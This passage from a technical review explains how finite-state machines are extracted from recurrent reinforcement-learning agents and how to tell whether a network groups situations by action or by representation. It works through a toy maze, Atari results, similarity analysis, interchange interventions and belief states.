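$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

An ordinary tanh is steep near zero, which makes the middle level hard to learn, but $\phi$ is flat there. At $x = 0.3$, tanh gives 0.29 and $\phi$ gives only 0.08. Rounding provides no useful gradient, so training passes the error back as if rounding had left its input unchanged.

The full procedure has five steps:

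1. **Record.** Run the trained agent and save its observations, the features that it computes from them, and its hidden vectors.
2. **Quantize.** Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden vectors, each to reconstruct its own input.
3. **Insert.** Place the feature autoencoder between the observation layers and the recurrent layer, and place the other one where the hidden state passes from one step to the next. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the agent's behaviour would not change.
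4. **Fine-tune.** If the score falls, train the altered network on the recorded play to match the original network's action probabilities. Koul and colleagues found this more stable than training it to match only the chosen action.
5. **Tabulate and minimize.** Run the altered network again and list every code that occurs. Build a table with a row for each hidden code, a column for each observation code and the next hidden code in each cell, then merge rows that lead to the same behaviour. Observation codes with identical effects merge as well.

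Quantization and minimization group states by different criteria. The quantizer learns to reconstruct vectors, so it tends to give similar vectors the same code even if they lead to different actions. Minimization compares only actions and transitions, so it can merge two codes whose vectors are far apart. A state in the final machine may therefore contain many separate regions of the original hidden space, and situations that share that state may still have different representations in the network.

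The two-number network shows how the quantizer can fail. Dropping the cue from every vector would add only 0.0001 to the average squared error, while dropping the position would add about 0.67. An encoder with few codes would therefore keep the position and lose the cue. Once the quantizer was inserted into the network, its decoder would return the same vector for L1 and R1, so the altered network would merge them even though the original had not. Minimization could not separate them again, but fine-tuning could, because it trains the network on actions and the missing cue causes errors at the junction.

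### Known machines and Atari games

In 2018, Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In their Mode Counter tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the matching action at every step. In the Amnesia version, the current observation always reveals the mode. In Blind, observations reveal nothing and the agent has to count steps through a fixed sequence. In Tracker, the agent has to both count steps and read the observation at the right moments.

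The method recovered the known machine in all but one setting. Minimization reduced the six or seven hidden codes in the Amnesia networks to four states, and the 12 or 13 codes in three of the four Blind settings to ten states. In three of the four Tracker settings, it reduced between 23 and 91 codes to ten states. In the fourth, which had the smallest encoders, it reduced 58 codes only to 50 states, and accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. Using either autoencoder alone gave perfect accuracy in that setting, so the problem came from their combined error.

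One of the Tomita languages shows more clearly how quantization error affects the number of states. The original network was perfectly accurate. With a code of 8 units, the quantized version was 96 per cent accurate, and minimization reduced its 192 codes to 115 states. With 16 units, it was perfectly accurate, and minimization reduced its 316 codes to the correct four. Minimization preserves all of the quantized network's behaviour, including its mistakes, so the errors introduced by the narrower encoder produced the extra states.

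Koul and colleagues had no known finite-state machine to recover for the Atari games, so they compared scores. The agents had 32 recurrent units. The ranges cover four combinations of encoder sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score of the extracted machine | Hidden codes | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
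| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The machines also showed how the agents used memory. In the three-state Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the machine needs no memory. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine ignores the screen, plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions. Such a policy can succeed because Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always have the same results. They point out that the loop is hard to notice by watching the agent play.

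### Rare states and unrecorded transitions

In the Breakout setting with the most codes, inserting the autoencoders lowered the score from 773 to 32, and fine-tuning raised it to 423. Minimization then reduced 1,898 codes to eight states without changing the score. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss in score to rare parts of the game. After clearing the first board, the agent has to press the fire button to continue, but the quantized network did not press it and ran out of time.

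Reconstruction error is an average over recorded vectors, so a situation that makes up one step in 10,000 barely affects it, even if half the score depends on that situation. Fine-tuning on recorded play has the same weakness. Koul and colleagues had the agent act partly at random to broaden the data for the autoencoders, but this did not prevent the failure. Recording more of the rare situations, or weighting errors by their effect on the score, might help.

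Recorded play also leaves most of the transition table empty. With 1,898 hidden codes and 1,874 observation codes, the Breakout table has about 3.6 million cells, and one step of play can fill at most one of them. Minimization methods for incomplete tables can merge two rows if their entries match wherever both rows have one. An empty cell can therefore permit a merger that a recorded transition would have ruled out.

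Suppose the recordings of the maze include "R, corridor, junction", but every recording after cue L stops in the corridor. The row for L1 then has no entry under "junction", so the table allows L1 to merge with R1. The merged machine matches all the recordings but turns right at the junction after cue L. One could fill the empty cell by decoding the vector for L1 and feeding it into the network together with "junction". In a large table, though, this would also fill cells for combinations that the environment never produces.

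A controller that agrees with the correct method on short recordings may still be wrong. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) built a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct method on every pair of numbers up to three digits long but stops too early on longer ones. The correct controller they used as a model has 11 states. Even a complete set of recordings from numbers of up to three digits could not distinguish the two controllers.

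### Testing a grouping by its transitions

Papazov and colleagues use such conflicts to choose how close two hidden vectors must be to be merged. They trained small recurrent controllers to copy the actions of programs that read and write symbols on a grid to add numbers, multiply them or simulate other programs. Each update multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix that depends on the current symbol and applies no nonlinear function.

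The procedure for extracting a machine links all recorded hidden vectors within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and vectors joined by a chain of links form a group. If a group leads to several groups on the same symbol, the procedure merges groups until each has only one successor per symbol. If this produces a contradiction, it halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again.

This procedure would separate the cues in the two-number network. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every L vector links to the R vector at the same position, so the machine would have to turn both left and right at the junction. The contradiction remains at 0.05 and 0.025. At 0.0125 all six vectors are separate, and minimization then gives the four correct groups.

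A small enough $\varepsilon$ always gives a consistent machine, because it puts every distinct vector in its own group. Finding a consistent machine is therefore weak evidence by itself. Checking whether the machine stops changing as recordings accumulate is more informative. In the case that Papazov and colleagues plot, it stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. Transitions that never occurred in the recordings stay undefined.

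The researchers also prove that the extracted controllers do their tasks correctly on inputs of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them. A proof carries over to the network only if no further input would change the controller extracted from it. The researchers support this condition by sampling but do not prove it.

In another of their designs, the hidden units themselves correspond to states, and the network learns a probability for each transition between them. Extra training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and one can then read off the most likely transition for each state and symbol. This removes the need to cluster, but it works only for networks built this way. These networks could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

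Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract machines to get a guaranteed figure for an agent's expected reward, which is generally intractable to compute exactly for a recurrent network. They train a recurrent agent, record its behaviour, and fit a finite controller to the recordings, using either an automata-learning method or a second network built to be readable. Given a full model of the task, they can calculate the controller's expected reward exactly. They report that this approach outperforms existing planning methods on tasks with many states.

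The controllers of Hudák and colleagues choose an action from both the memory state and the current observation, so they need fewer states than a Moore machine, which has a fixed action for each state. In the maze, such a controller needs only one memory state for each cue after the first step, because the observation shows whether to walk or turn. Hudák and colleagues treat the recurrent agent as a black box and do not use its hidden vectors, so the controller's states give no evidence about which hidden vectors the network has merged. The reward they calculate is also the controller's, not the network's.

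### Memory that moves in loops

All these methods assume that a fairly short list of states can describe the memory, which is doubtful when hidden states spread smoothly over a surface, as in Xu and Barak's position networks. With Papazov and colleagues' linking rule, densely sampled vectors on such a surface would form one group if $\varepsilon$ were larger than the gaps between samples, and many tiny groups if it were smaller. With k-means, the boundaries would depend mostly on the choice of $k$.

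Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, give recent evidence of a memory that a short list of states might describe poorly. They trained agents on mazes and on video games with randomly generated levels. The agents included simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a state-space model that also carries a hidden state from step to step. In the maze task, the agent sees only a 3-by-3 window of a 10-by-10 grid. It plays the same maze several times and keeps its hidden state when it returns to the start.

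Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden vector moved around a closed loop and repeated the loop in each later episode. If Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden vector or the agent's position, the hidden vector soon returned to the loop. A loop that attracts nearby paths in this way is called a limit cycle. To measure the attraction, they ran pairs of episodes from slightly different starting points and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changed at each step. The gaps in between cancel, so the average depends only on the first and the last:

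$$\lambda = \frac{\log(\delta_{t+K}/\delta_t)}{K-1}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the gap at step $t$, measured over the hidden state and the environment together, and $K$ was 1,000. A negative $\lambda$ means that the gap shrinks. $\lambda$ was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that each return to the start brings a similar series of observations, and that this regular input draws the hidden state into a repeating path.

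A finite machine can represent one such loop. If the loop repeats exactly every 20 steps, 20 states are enough, and the Bowling machine already has this form. Merging nearby vectors on the same loop is also safer because the small differences between them fade over time.

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, extracted a finite-state machine from a GRU-based controller that holds an underwater platform in place against strong, changing currents. They adapted the quantized-bottleneck method to the controller's continuous observations and controls. The resulting machine had too many states to interpret, so they kept only those that occurred under many different patterns of current. In about 70 per cent of test episodes, the controller cycled among these key states. The simplified machine shows the cycles but omits whatever the controller did in states that occurred under only a few patterns.

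A whole family of loops is a harder case for a finite machine. Li and colleagues compared the routes that their agents took with the centres of the corresponding loops in hidden space. Similar routes had similar loops, and differences in length and direction were arranged in much the same way in both. They measured the match with canonical correlation, which finds the directions in two sets of data that vary together most closely. The correlation stayed above 0.7 in all ten leading directions for trained networks, but it fell sharply after the first three for an untrained network made to output the same actions.

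They then set only the matching directions of the hidden state to their values for the best route and randomized everything else. The typical time to settle on that route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomized only the matching directions, the advantage disappeared. Graded differences between loops thus affected what the agent did.

Li and colleagues did not extract finite machines, so the consequences for extraction are an inference. Clustering could give each loop its own set of states, but the state labels would not show that loops for similar routes lie close together. The number of states would also probably grow with every new maze. Extracting machines from more and more mazes, as Papazov and colleagues did with more and more runs, would test whether that number levels off. The loops may depend on the agent repeatedly returning to the start. Li and colleagues studied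 only tasks with these repeated returns, and they note that agents in continuing tasks may instead settle at fixed points or follow irregular paths.

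## Telling grouping by action from grouping by representation

An extraction method may group situations because the network gives them nearly the same hidden vector, or only because the network acts the same way in them, as in a minimized machine. Clusters of nearby vectors can also mislead, because they may match the agent's actions while the network represents something else that varies with the action.

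A pair of situations can call for the same action or different ones, and its hidden vectors can be near or distant. The maze provides an example of each combination:

| | Near hidden vectors | Distant hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | L0 and L1, if the network ignores position | L1 and R1, if the network keeps the cue well apart |
| Different action | L2 and R2 in the two-number network | L1 and L2 in most networks |

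If two situations share an action and their vectors are close together, the network may be grouping them by action, but it may equally be grouping them by observation, value or future behaviour. If they share an action and their vectors are far apart, the network keeps a difference that is not needed to choose the current action. That difference may matter later, as the cue does, or it may never matter, as with the redundant copies that van Rossem and Saxe found in their parity network.

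If two hidden vectors are close together but produce different actions, the readout is responding to a small difference, and a clustering tolerance that merges them is too coarse. Distant vectors with different actions are the least informative combination, since the readout can only produce different actions from vectors that differ. How close counts as near depends on the network. One reference is the distance between the vectors from repeated visits to the same task state.

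Situations that share an action usually share other things too. In the maze, the agent goes forward at every step before the junction, so those steps also come early in the episode and have lower values. In Pong, the paddle tends to move up when the ball is high, and frames with a high ball look alike, so even an untrained network would tend to give them similar vectors. Agents also often repeat an action for several steps in a row. Where the update blends the new hidden vector with the old one, as in Xu and Barak's network, neighbouring steps have similar vectors whatever they represent.

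### An average that points the wrong way

Suppose a network with two hidden units solves the maze and gives the six task states these vectors:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue L | L0 = (0, 0) | L1 = (0, 1) | L2 = (0, 5) |
| Cue R | R0 = (3, 0) | R1 = (3, 1) | R2 = (3, 5) |

Six of the 15 pairs share an action, and their mean distance is about 2.39. The other nine have a mean distance of about 4.74. Anyone who computed only these two averages would probably conclude that the network groups situations by action.

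But the cue still separates the corridor states. L1 and R1, which both call for "forward", are 3 apart, and so are L2 and R2, which call for opposite turns. At a given position, then, vectors that share an action are no closer than vectors that don't. The average distances for same-action and different-action pairs differ because the second unit jumps from 1 to 5 at the junction. Eight of the nine different-action pairs cross that jump, and none of the same-action pairs does.

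Single-linkage clustering joins points through chains of short links, as the linking rule of Papazov and colleagues does, and its groups depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 2, the groups are {L0, L1}, {R0, R1}, {L2} and {R2}, the same four that minimization found. At 3.5, they are {L0, L1, R0, R1} and {L2, R2}. These groups follow position, and the second contains both a left turn and a right turn. No threshold gives the three groups defined by action, because any threshold that joins L1 to R1 also joins L2 to R2.

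### Distances within one action

A simple test is to compare distances only among situations that share an action. Among the four "forward" states, pairs with the same cue are 1 apart and pairs with different cues are 3.08 apart on average. A network that grouped by action alone would show no such gap.

A large gap shows that the network separates the cues, but a network can also separate them with a small gap. Suppose the first unit took the values 0 and 0.3 instead of 0 and 3, and the weights that read it were ten times larger. A linear network would behave the same. Same-cue pairs would still be 1 apart, but different-cue pairs would be only 0.67 apart on average. Judging by these distances, the network would seem to ignore the cue, even though it would turn correctly every time.

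### Fitting rival explanations together

Representational similarity analysis can compare several explanations at once. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method to relate brain recordings to computational models, whose units have no obvious counterparts in the recordings. The analyst computes the dissimilarity between every pair of activity patterns and compares the resulting matrices, without having to match individual units. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to test a model by comparing the distance matrix it predicts with the measured one.

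For the maze, the action matrix has a 0 for each pair that shares an action and a 1 for each pair that does not. The cue and the observation give matrices of the same kind, and so does the distinction between junction and corridor (counting position 0 as corridor). For value, each entry is the difference between the two optimal values. The correlations with the 15 measured distances are:

| Explanation | Correlation with distance |
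|---|---|
| Junction or corridor | 0.84 |
| Action | 0.78 |
| Value | 0.62 |
| Cue | 0.26 |
| Observation | 0.21 |

The action matrix does well because it agrees with the junction-or-corridor matrix on 14 of the 15 pairs, differing only on the pair L2 and R2. The cue has a low correlation, even though one unit stores only the cue, because the other unit varies more and dominates the distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes the same weakness in a comparison of many pairs of feed-forward networks. Networks that had learned the same two tasks should come out as more alike than others, but the comparison can mislead when some features drive the representation more than others. Euclidean distance is especially prone to this because it is sensitive to variance.

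Fitting the matrices together corrects the impression that action matters. Squared distances are convenient here because they add across units. For any pair in the example, the squared distance is 9 if the cues differ and 0 if they don't, plus an amount for the two positions:

| Positions of the pair | Added to the squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 |
| 0 and 2 | 25 |

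This accounts for all 15 distances exactly. If the action and observation matrices are in the same fit, both get a weight of zero.

The task state needs to be split into cue and position, because a matrix that only marks whether two task states are the same has a 1 for every pair and so can't explain why some pairs are closer than others. In this maze, position also determines value, so no fit can separate the two unless the task changes, for example by doubling the reward for the correct turn after L.

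Even a well-designed fit describes only the geometry, which can vary without changing the function a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this in deep linear networks, where the mathematics is tractable and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Without a further constraint, the similarity matrix can vary widely among these settings, and the correlation between two networks fluctuates unpredictably whether or not they compute the same function. Some constraints force a unique similarity matrix, which makes the correlations stable. But two different constraints of this kind give different matrices, so networks that compute the same function can still match imperfectly.

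The way researchers obtain activity patterns can also create structure. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that estimating patterns from noisy brain images by linear regression introduces spurious similarities, particularly with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Reading a network's hidden vectors directly avoids this bias but not confounds in the task itself, such as the agent always meeting the corridor before the junction. Each state appears in five of the 15 distances, so the distances are not independent, and a significance test should shuffle the state labels instead of treating the pairs as separate data.

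### Decoding with the action held fixed

Similarity analysis can miss a small but reliable difference between hidden states. A decoder, such as the linear probe Allchin used, can detect it by learning to predict the task state from the hidden vector. The task states being compared must share the same action, or the decoder may succeed using only information about the action.

Suppose the junction had a sign that repeated the cue, so the network needed no memory and its hidden state recorded only the action. A decoder for the cue would always be right at the junction, where the action reveals the side, and right half the time elsewhere. Its accuracy would be two-thirds over the six task states, well above chance, but only one half over the "forward" states. In the two-unit example above, by contrast, a decoder can identify the cue perfectly even within the "forward" states by checking whether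 the first unit is above 1.5.

Comparing only L1 with R1 is better still, because this holds the observation fixed, whereas the observation at position 0 is the cue itself. The decoder also needs testing on held-out episodes, because in a network with 100 units, a linear decoder can fit almost any labelling of a few dozen vectors, including a random one.

If a decoder can recover the cue from the hidden state, the state contains the cue, which rules out grouping by action alone. This does not show that the network uses the cue. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. The parity network is a trained example, since it keeps a record of short strings that it does not use. Failure to decode the cue is weak evidence that it is absent, because the hidden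 state may contain it in a form that a linear decoder cannot read.

### Distinguishing sequences

Searching for a distinguishing sequence tests whether a difference affects behaviour. In the example, "junction" distinguishes L1 from R1, but no sequence distinguishes L0 from L1. A decoder can still separate L0 from L1 using the second unit, so the network represents this part of the position without using it.

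A search that finds no difference in behaviour between two states is weaker evidence than one that finds a difference. In a machine with $n$ states, some sequence of fewer than $n$ inputs will reveal any such difference, so an exhaustive search is finite. A network with continuous hidden vectors has no known $n$, and two vectors that agree for 50 steps may disagree at the 51st. Finding a difference in behaviour also doesn't show where in the hidden state the two differ, since the result would be the same whether one unit stored the cue or all of them did.

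### Swapping hidden states

An interchange intervention can locate the difference. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. In the notation of *PLOT* (2026), the output is

$$N\big(x^b;\ \text{do}(s \leftarrow s(x^s))\big),$$

where $N$ is the network, $x^b$ and $x^s$ are the base and source inputs, and $s$ is the part of the state that the researcher replaces.

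Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the result at one location. If so, copying the value at that location from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network matches such predictions for every pair of inputs, the location stores the intermediate sum and the rest of the network uses it. The value there may also correlate with the third number, but the swap would show that the network doesn't use that information from this location.

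In the maze, the simplest swap is to replace L1's hidden state with R1's and then show the agent "junction". In the two-unit example, the agent now turns right, even though it saw the cue L. If the network had merged L1 and R1, the swap would not change the turn.

Replacing the whole hidden state with the one from R adds little to the search for distinguishing sequences, because the hidden state carries everything forward and the agent must then act exactly as if it had seen R. If it doesn't, the swap left out something that also carries information forward, such as the memory cells of an LSTM or the last action as a separate input.

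Replacing one unit at a time can also show where the network stores the cue. With L1 = (0, 1) as the base and R0 = (3, 0) as the source, copying the first unit gives (3, 1), the vector for R1, and "junction" now leads to a right turn. Copying the second unit instead gives (0, 0), the vector for L0, and the agent still turns left after "corridor, junction". The turn depends on the first unit, so the network stores the cue there.

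Real networks rarely have a separate unit for each variable. If the axes of the example were rotated by 45 degrees, both units would mix cue and position. Copying one of them from R0 to L1 would give the vector (2, −1) in the original coordinates, which does not correspond to any task state, so the network's response would be hard to interpret. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) addresses this problem with the distributed interchange intervention, which transforms the state into new coordinates, makes the swap there and transforms it back. Researchers still have to find the right coordinates, and an extensive search can find some that fit the tested pairs by chance, so the result needs checking on new pairs.

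The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. It needs a baseline because a wrong hypothesis can score well above zero. Suppose the hypothesis is that the second unit stores the cue, which is false, and the test covers all 16 ordered pairs of the four "forward" states, including each state with itself. Copying that unit never changes the turn, so the prediction is right exactly when base and source already share a cue. Eight pairs do, so the hypothesis scores 50 per cent.

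Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. A transformer with 88 per cent accuracy on new sentences partly followed the structure of a hand-written logical model. A recurrent network fitted its training data almost perfectly but reached 46 per cent on new sentences, and the swaps revealed no such structure in it.

Swapping two hidden states shows whether the difference between them affects the network's actions, but not how the network groups them. In the example, exchanging L0 and L1 changes no action, although their vectors are 1 apart and a decoder can distinguish them. A claim that the network has merged two situations therefore needs evidence from distances or a decoder as well as from the swap.

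### Decision points in Atari agents

The same ambiguity appears at large scale in published work on game-playing agents. Danesh and colleagues extracted machines with the quantized-bottleneck method and did not minimize them. In their experience, a minimal machine shows overall properties, such as whether the agent uses memory, but makes it hard to see how observations affect its decisions. They compare it to the shortest possible program for a task, which is usually hard to read.

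Minimization reduced the machine for Pong from 383 states to three with one pair of bottleneck sizes, and from 384 to four with a larger pair. Four game frames that a person would see as quite different situations all led into the same state of the minimal machine. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state of the minimal machine covered an early frame full of rewards, a frame with a ghost close by, one with no ghost near, and one from almost the end of the game.

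These merged states group frames by behaviour, so they are not evidence that the network represents the frames alike. The frames' appearance doesn't show how similar the hidden vectors are either, since a network may well ignore what a person finds striking. The number of codes before minimization is better evidence, and it suggests that the Pong network represented hundreds of situations differently, though the encoder also affects that number.

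Danesh and colleagues simplified the unminimized machines with four reductions, which change how the machine looks on paper and leave its behaviour as it was:

- A series of states with no branches becomes a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- A loop that the agent goes through only once on each visit becomes part of the series around it.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one arrow, labelled with the number of observations.
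- The periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect become one arrow each.

This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. To see which parts of the screen matter there, the researchers took two frames that lead to different branches and divided the difference in the encoder's response among the pixels.

In Pong, the simplified drawing has one decision point, reached once per round, with three loops leading out of it. Two frames that lead to different loops look almost identical, and the pixel analysis highlights the ball and the tips of the paddles. Danesh and colleagues traced the choice of loop to the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between even and odd rounds. Someone who saw only the highlighted pixels could have concluded that the agent was sensibly watching the ball.

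They then tested whether such branches matter for the score. Functional pruning removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, beginning with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it takes the most used one instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays out. Unlike minimization, pruning can change what the agent does. The table gives the results before and after pruning for one pair of bottleneck sizes per task:

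| Task | Decision points | States | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 9 → 2 | 12 → 4 | −77.1 → −80.7 |
| CartPole | 6 → 2 | 7 → 4 | 500 → 500 |
| LunarLander | 195 → 184 | 1,426 → 1,387 | 180.5 → 172.2 |
| Bowling | 5 → 0 | 630 → 546 | 60 → 60 |
| Boxing | 0 → 0 | 1,097 → 1,097 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout | 5 → 0 | 1,659 → 1,598 | 404 → 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 → 0 | 895 → 776 | 3,060 → 3,080 |
| Pong | 2 → 0 | 384 → 271 | 21 → 21 |
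| Seaquest | 18 → 0 | 2,244 → 1,834 | 2,580 → 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 → 0 | 1,914 → 1,832 | 1,820 → 1,820 |

Every Atari machine ended with no decision points. Each could play a fixed sequence of actions without input from the screen and score at least as well as before. The first three tasks involve chance, and some decision points remained in their machines. The pruned CartPole machine, for example, pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes it right.

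The pruning result is about what the game requires, and it does not show that the original networks ignored the screen. In Pong, the network did respond to the ball's starting position, but that response made no difference to the score.

Danesh and colleagues found the same pattern in agents they trained with R2D2, a different learning algorithm. They had less success with versions of Atari games that include chance, where different episodes produced mostly different states and the machines were too complex to analyse. They could not tell whether the method is unsuited to such games or the networks store many separate action sequences and pick whichever best matches the current screen.

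### Two readings of Pong

The pruned machine of Danesh and colleagues relies on its place in a sequence, without needing input from the screen. Koul and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their three-state Pong machine, which reacts to the current observation and needs no memory.

Both groups used deterministic versions of the games, and a deterministic game allows both readings. Imagine a game that repeats the same four steps:

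| Step | Frame | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | up |
| 2 | B | down |
| 3 | C | up |
| 4 | D | stay |

One controller responds to the current frame, moving up for A and C, moving down for B and staying still for D. Another ignores the frames and repeats "up, down, up, stay". Both match the recordings perfectly and play the game equally well. Telling them apart requires showing a frame out of order. If C appeared at step 2, the first controller would move up and the second would move down.

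Minimization turns the second controller into the first because the transition table has empty cells. The recordings contain only frame B after step 1 and only frame D after step 3. The states after these two steps share the action "up", and no column has an entry in both of their rows, so they can merge. The merged state goes to "down" on B and to "stay" on D, which makes it a decision point, although neither original state was one.

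If the transition table is complete and the next state never depends on the observation, merging equivalent states cannot introduce such a dependence. Yet Danesh and colleagues report this happening in their own machines. For one of their R2D2 agents for Pong, minimization reduced a machine with 291 states and no decision points to three states, all of them decision points. The apparent dependence on the observation must have come from combinations of state and observation that never occurred in the recordings.

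Gaps in the recordings also weaken the case for the fixed-sequence reading. If the agent always plays the same game and nearly every step has its own code, almost every state has only one recorded successor. The machine then has hardly any decision points, even if the network would respond strongly to a screen it had not seen at that step.

Other games show similar disagreements. Koul and colleagues concluded that their Boxing agent uses both memory and observations, but Danesh and colleagues' Boxing machine had no decision points even before pruning. For Bowling, Koul and colleagues found a single observation code and at most 49 states, while Danesh and colleagues found 552 observation codes and 630 states.

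The two groups probably did not analyse the same trained networks. Their descriptions of the architecture differ in one detail: the last image-processing layer has four filters in the earlier study and eight in the later one. With the same bottleneck sizes, their Pong machines had 380 and 384 states before minimization. Ecosyste.ms' *Differential Integrated Gradient* reproduces the instructions for the later study's code, which direct users to models from the earlier project's repository. This shows that the studies share code, but not that they used the same weights. Differences between the networks could therefore explain part of the disagreement over Boxing and Bowling. Pong can be explained without them, because the R2D2 agent alone yields both readings.

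Swapping hidden states in the original network could directly test the two readings of Pong. The test would pair the hidden state from one moment of the game with a frame from another moment that calls for a different action, then record what the network does. If the action matched the frame across many such pairs, the agent would be reacting to the screen, and if it matched the hidden state, the agent would be following a sequence. If the action matched the frame for some pairs and the hidden state for others, neither three states nor a fixed sequence would describe the network.

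## What merged states keep about hidden variables

In the maze, a single look at the cue reveals which side is correct. In many tasks, such hidden variables remain uncertain, and an agent must weigh the possibilities to act optimally. The belief state, which gives the probability of each task state given the history, contains all the information the agent needs to do so.

### The belief state and its update

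Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of task state $s$. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next task state and $O$ the probabilities of each observation. The sum in the numerator is the probability of reaching $s'$ after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. The factor $O(o' \mid s')$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation more likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

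Suppose the maze now has no reliable cue. Instead, the agent sees a sign, L or R, at every step before the junction, and each sign is right with probability 0.8. The probability that left is correct starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after one L and to 0.94 after two, and falls back to 0.8 if the third sign is R. Each L multiplies the odds on left by four and each R divides them by four, so the order of the signs does not matter. Eight different histories of three signs give only four beliefs:

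| Signs so far | Probability that left is correct |
|---|---|
| LLL | 0.985 |
| LLR, LRL, RLL | 0.8 |
| LRR, RLR, RRL | 0.2 |
| RRR | 0.015 |

An agent can merge two histories without loss if they lead to the same belief. The belief and the next action determine the probabilities of the next reward and observation. After the same action and observation, the update formula gives the same new belief for both histories, so they have no distinguishing sequence.

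The belief can therefore serve as the state of a fully visible task called the belief MDP. The reward for an action in this task is the action's average reward over the possible states of the original task. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original task. If only finitely many beliefs can occur, a finite machine with essentially one state per belief is enough. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for tasks whose rewards depend on a hidden machine, where the belief also covers that machine's state. A task with signs in a corridor of unlimited length has no limit on the number of possible beliefs.

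### When part of the belief is enough

Histories with different beliefs can also merge. In the original maze, for example, the six task states give six different beliefs but fall into only four behaviour-equivalent groups.

How much of the belief the agent needs also depends on how many signs may still come. If the junction comes right after the third sign, the agent only needs to know which side is more likely, so the four beliefs in the table reduce to two groups. If two more signs may come first, it needs to distinguish all four. For example, two more R signs lower the probability of left to 0.8 after LLL but to 0.2 after LLR, so the agent should turn left in the first case and right in the second.

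Memory can also leave out any information the agent will see again when it needs it. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* splits the task state into an observed part and a hidden part and tracks probabilities only for the hidden part. Those probabilities and the observed part together still give the complete belief.

A trained network may thus keep less information than the belief contains without acting any worse. It may also keep more, for example by giving LLR and LRL different hidden vectors.

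### How much hidden states reveal about the belief

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, measured the mutual information between a network's hidden state and the belief as the network learned. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief. They trained agents with a recurrent version of DQN, using five recurrent designs and four training runs for each.

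Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors with many dimensions, so they estimated it with a second network, $F$. This network receives pairs of a hidden state $h$ and a belief $b$, and learns to give high scores to pairs from the same history and low scores to pairs from different histories. Its scores give a lower bound:

$$I(h;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{same history}}\big[F(h,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{F(h,b)}\big]$$

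The tasks were T-mazes and Mountain Hike. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, the agent also does not know which way it is facing. Positions on the mountain are continuous, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief in this task with a set of sample positions.

Both the return and the mutual information rose during training, and the two were correlated on every task:

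| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the T-maze without random moves, the belief always identifies one of 102 task states, so a hidden state can carry at most $\log_2 102$, or about 6.67 bits, of information about it. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

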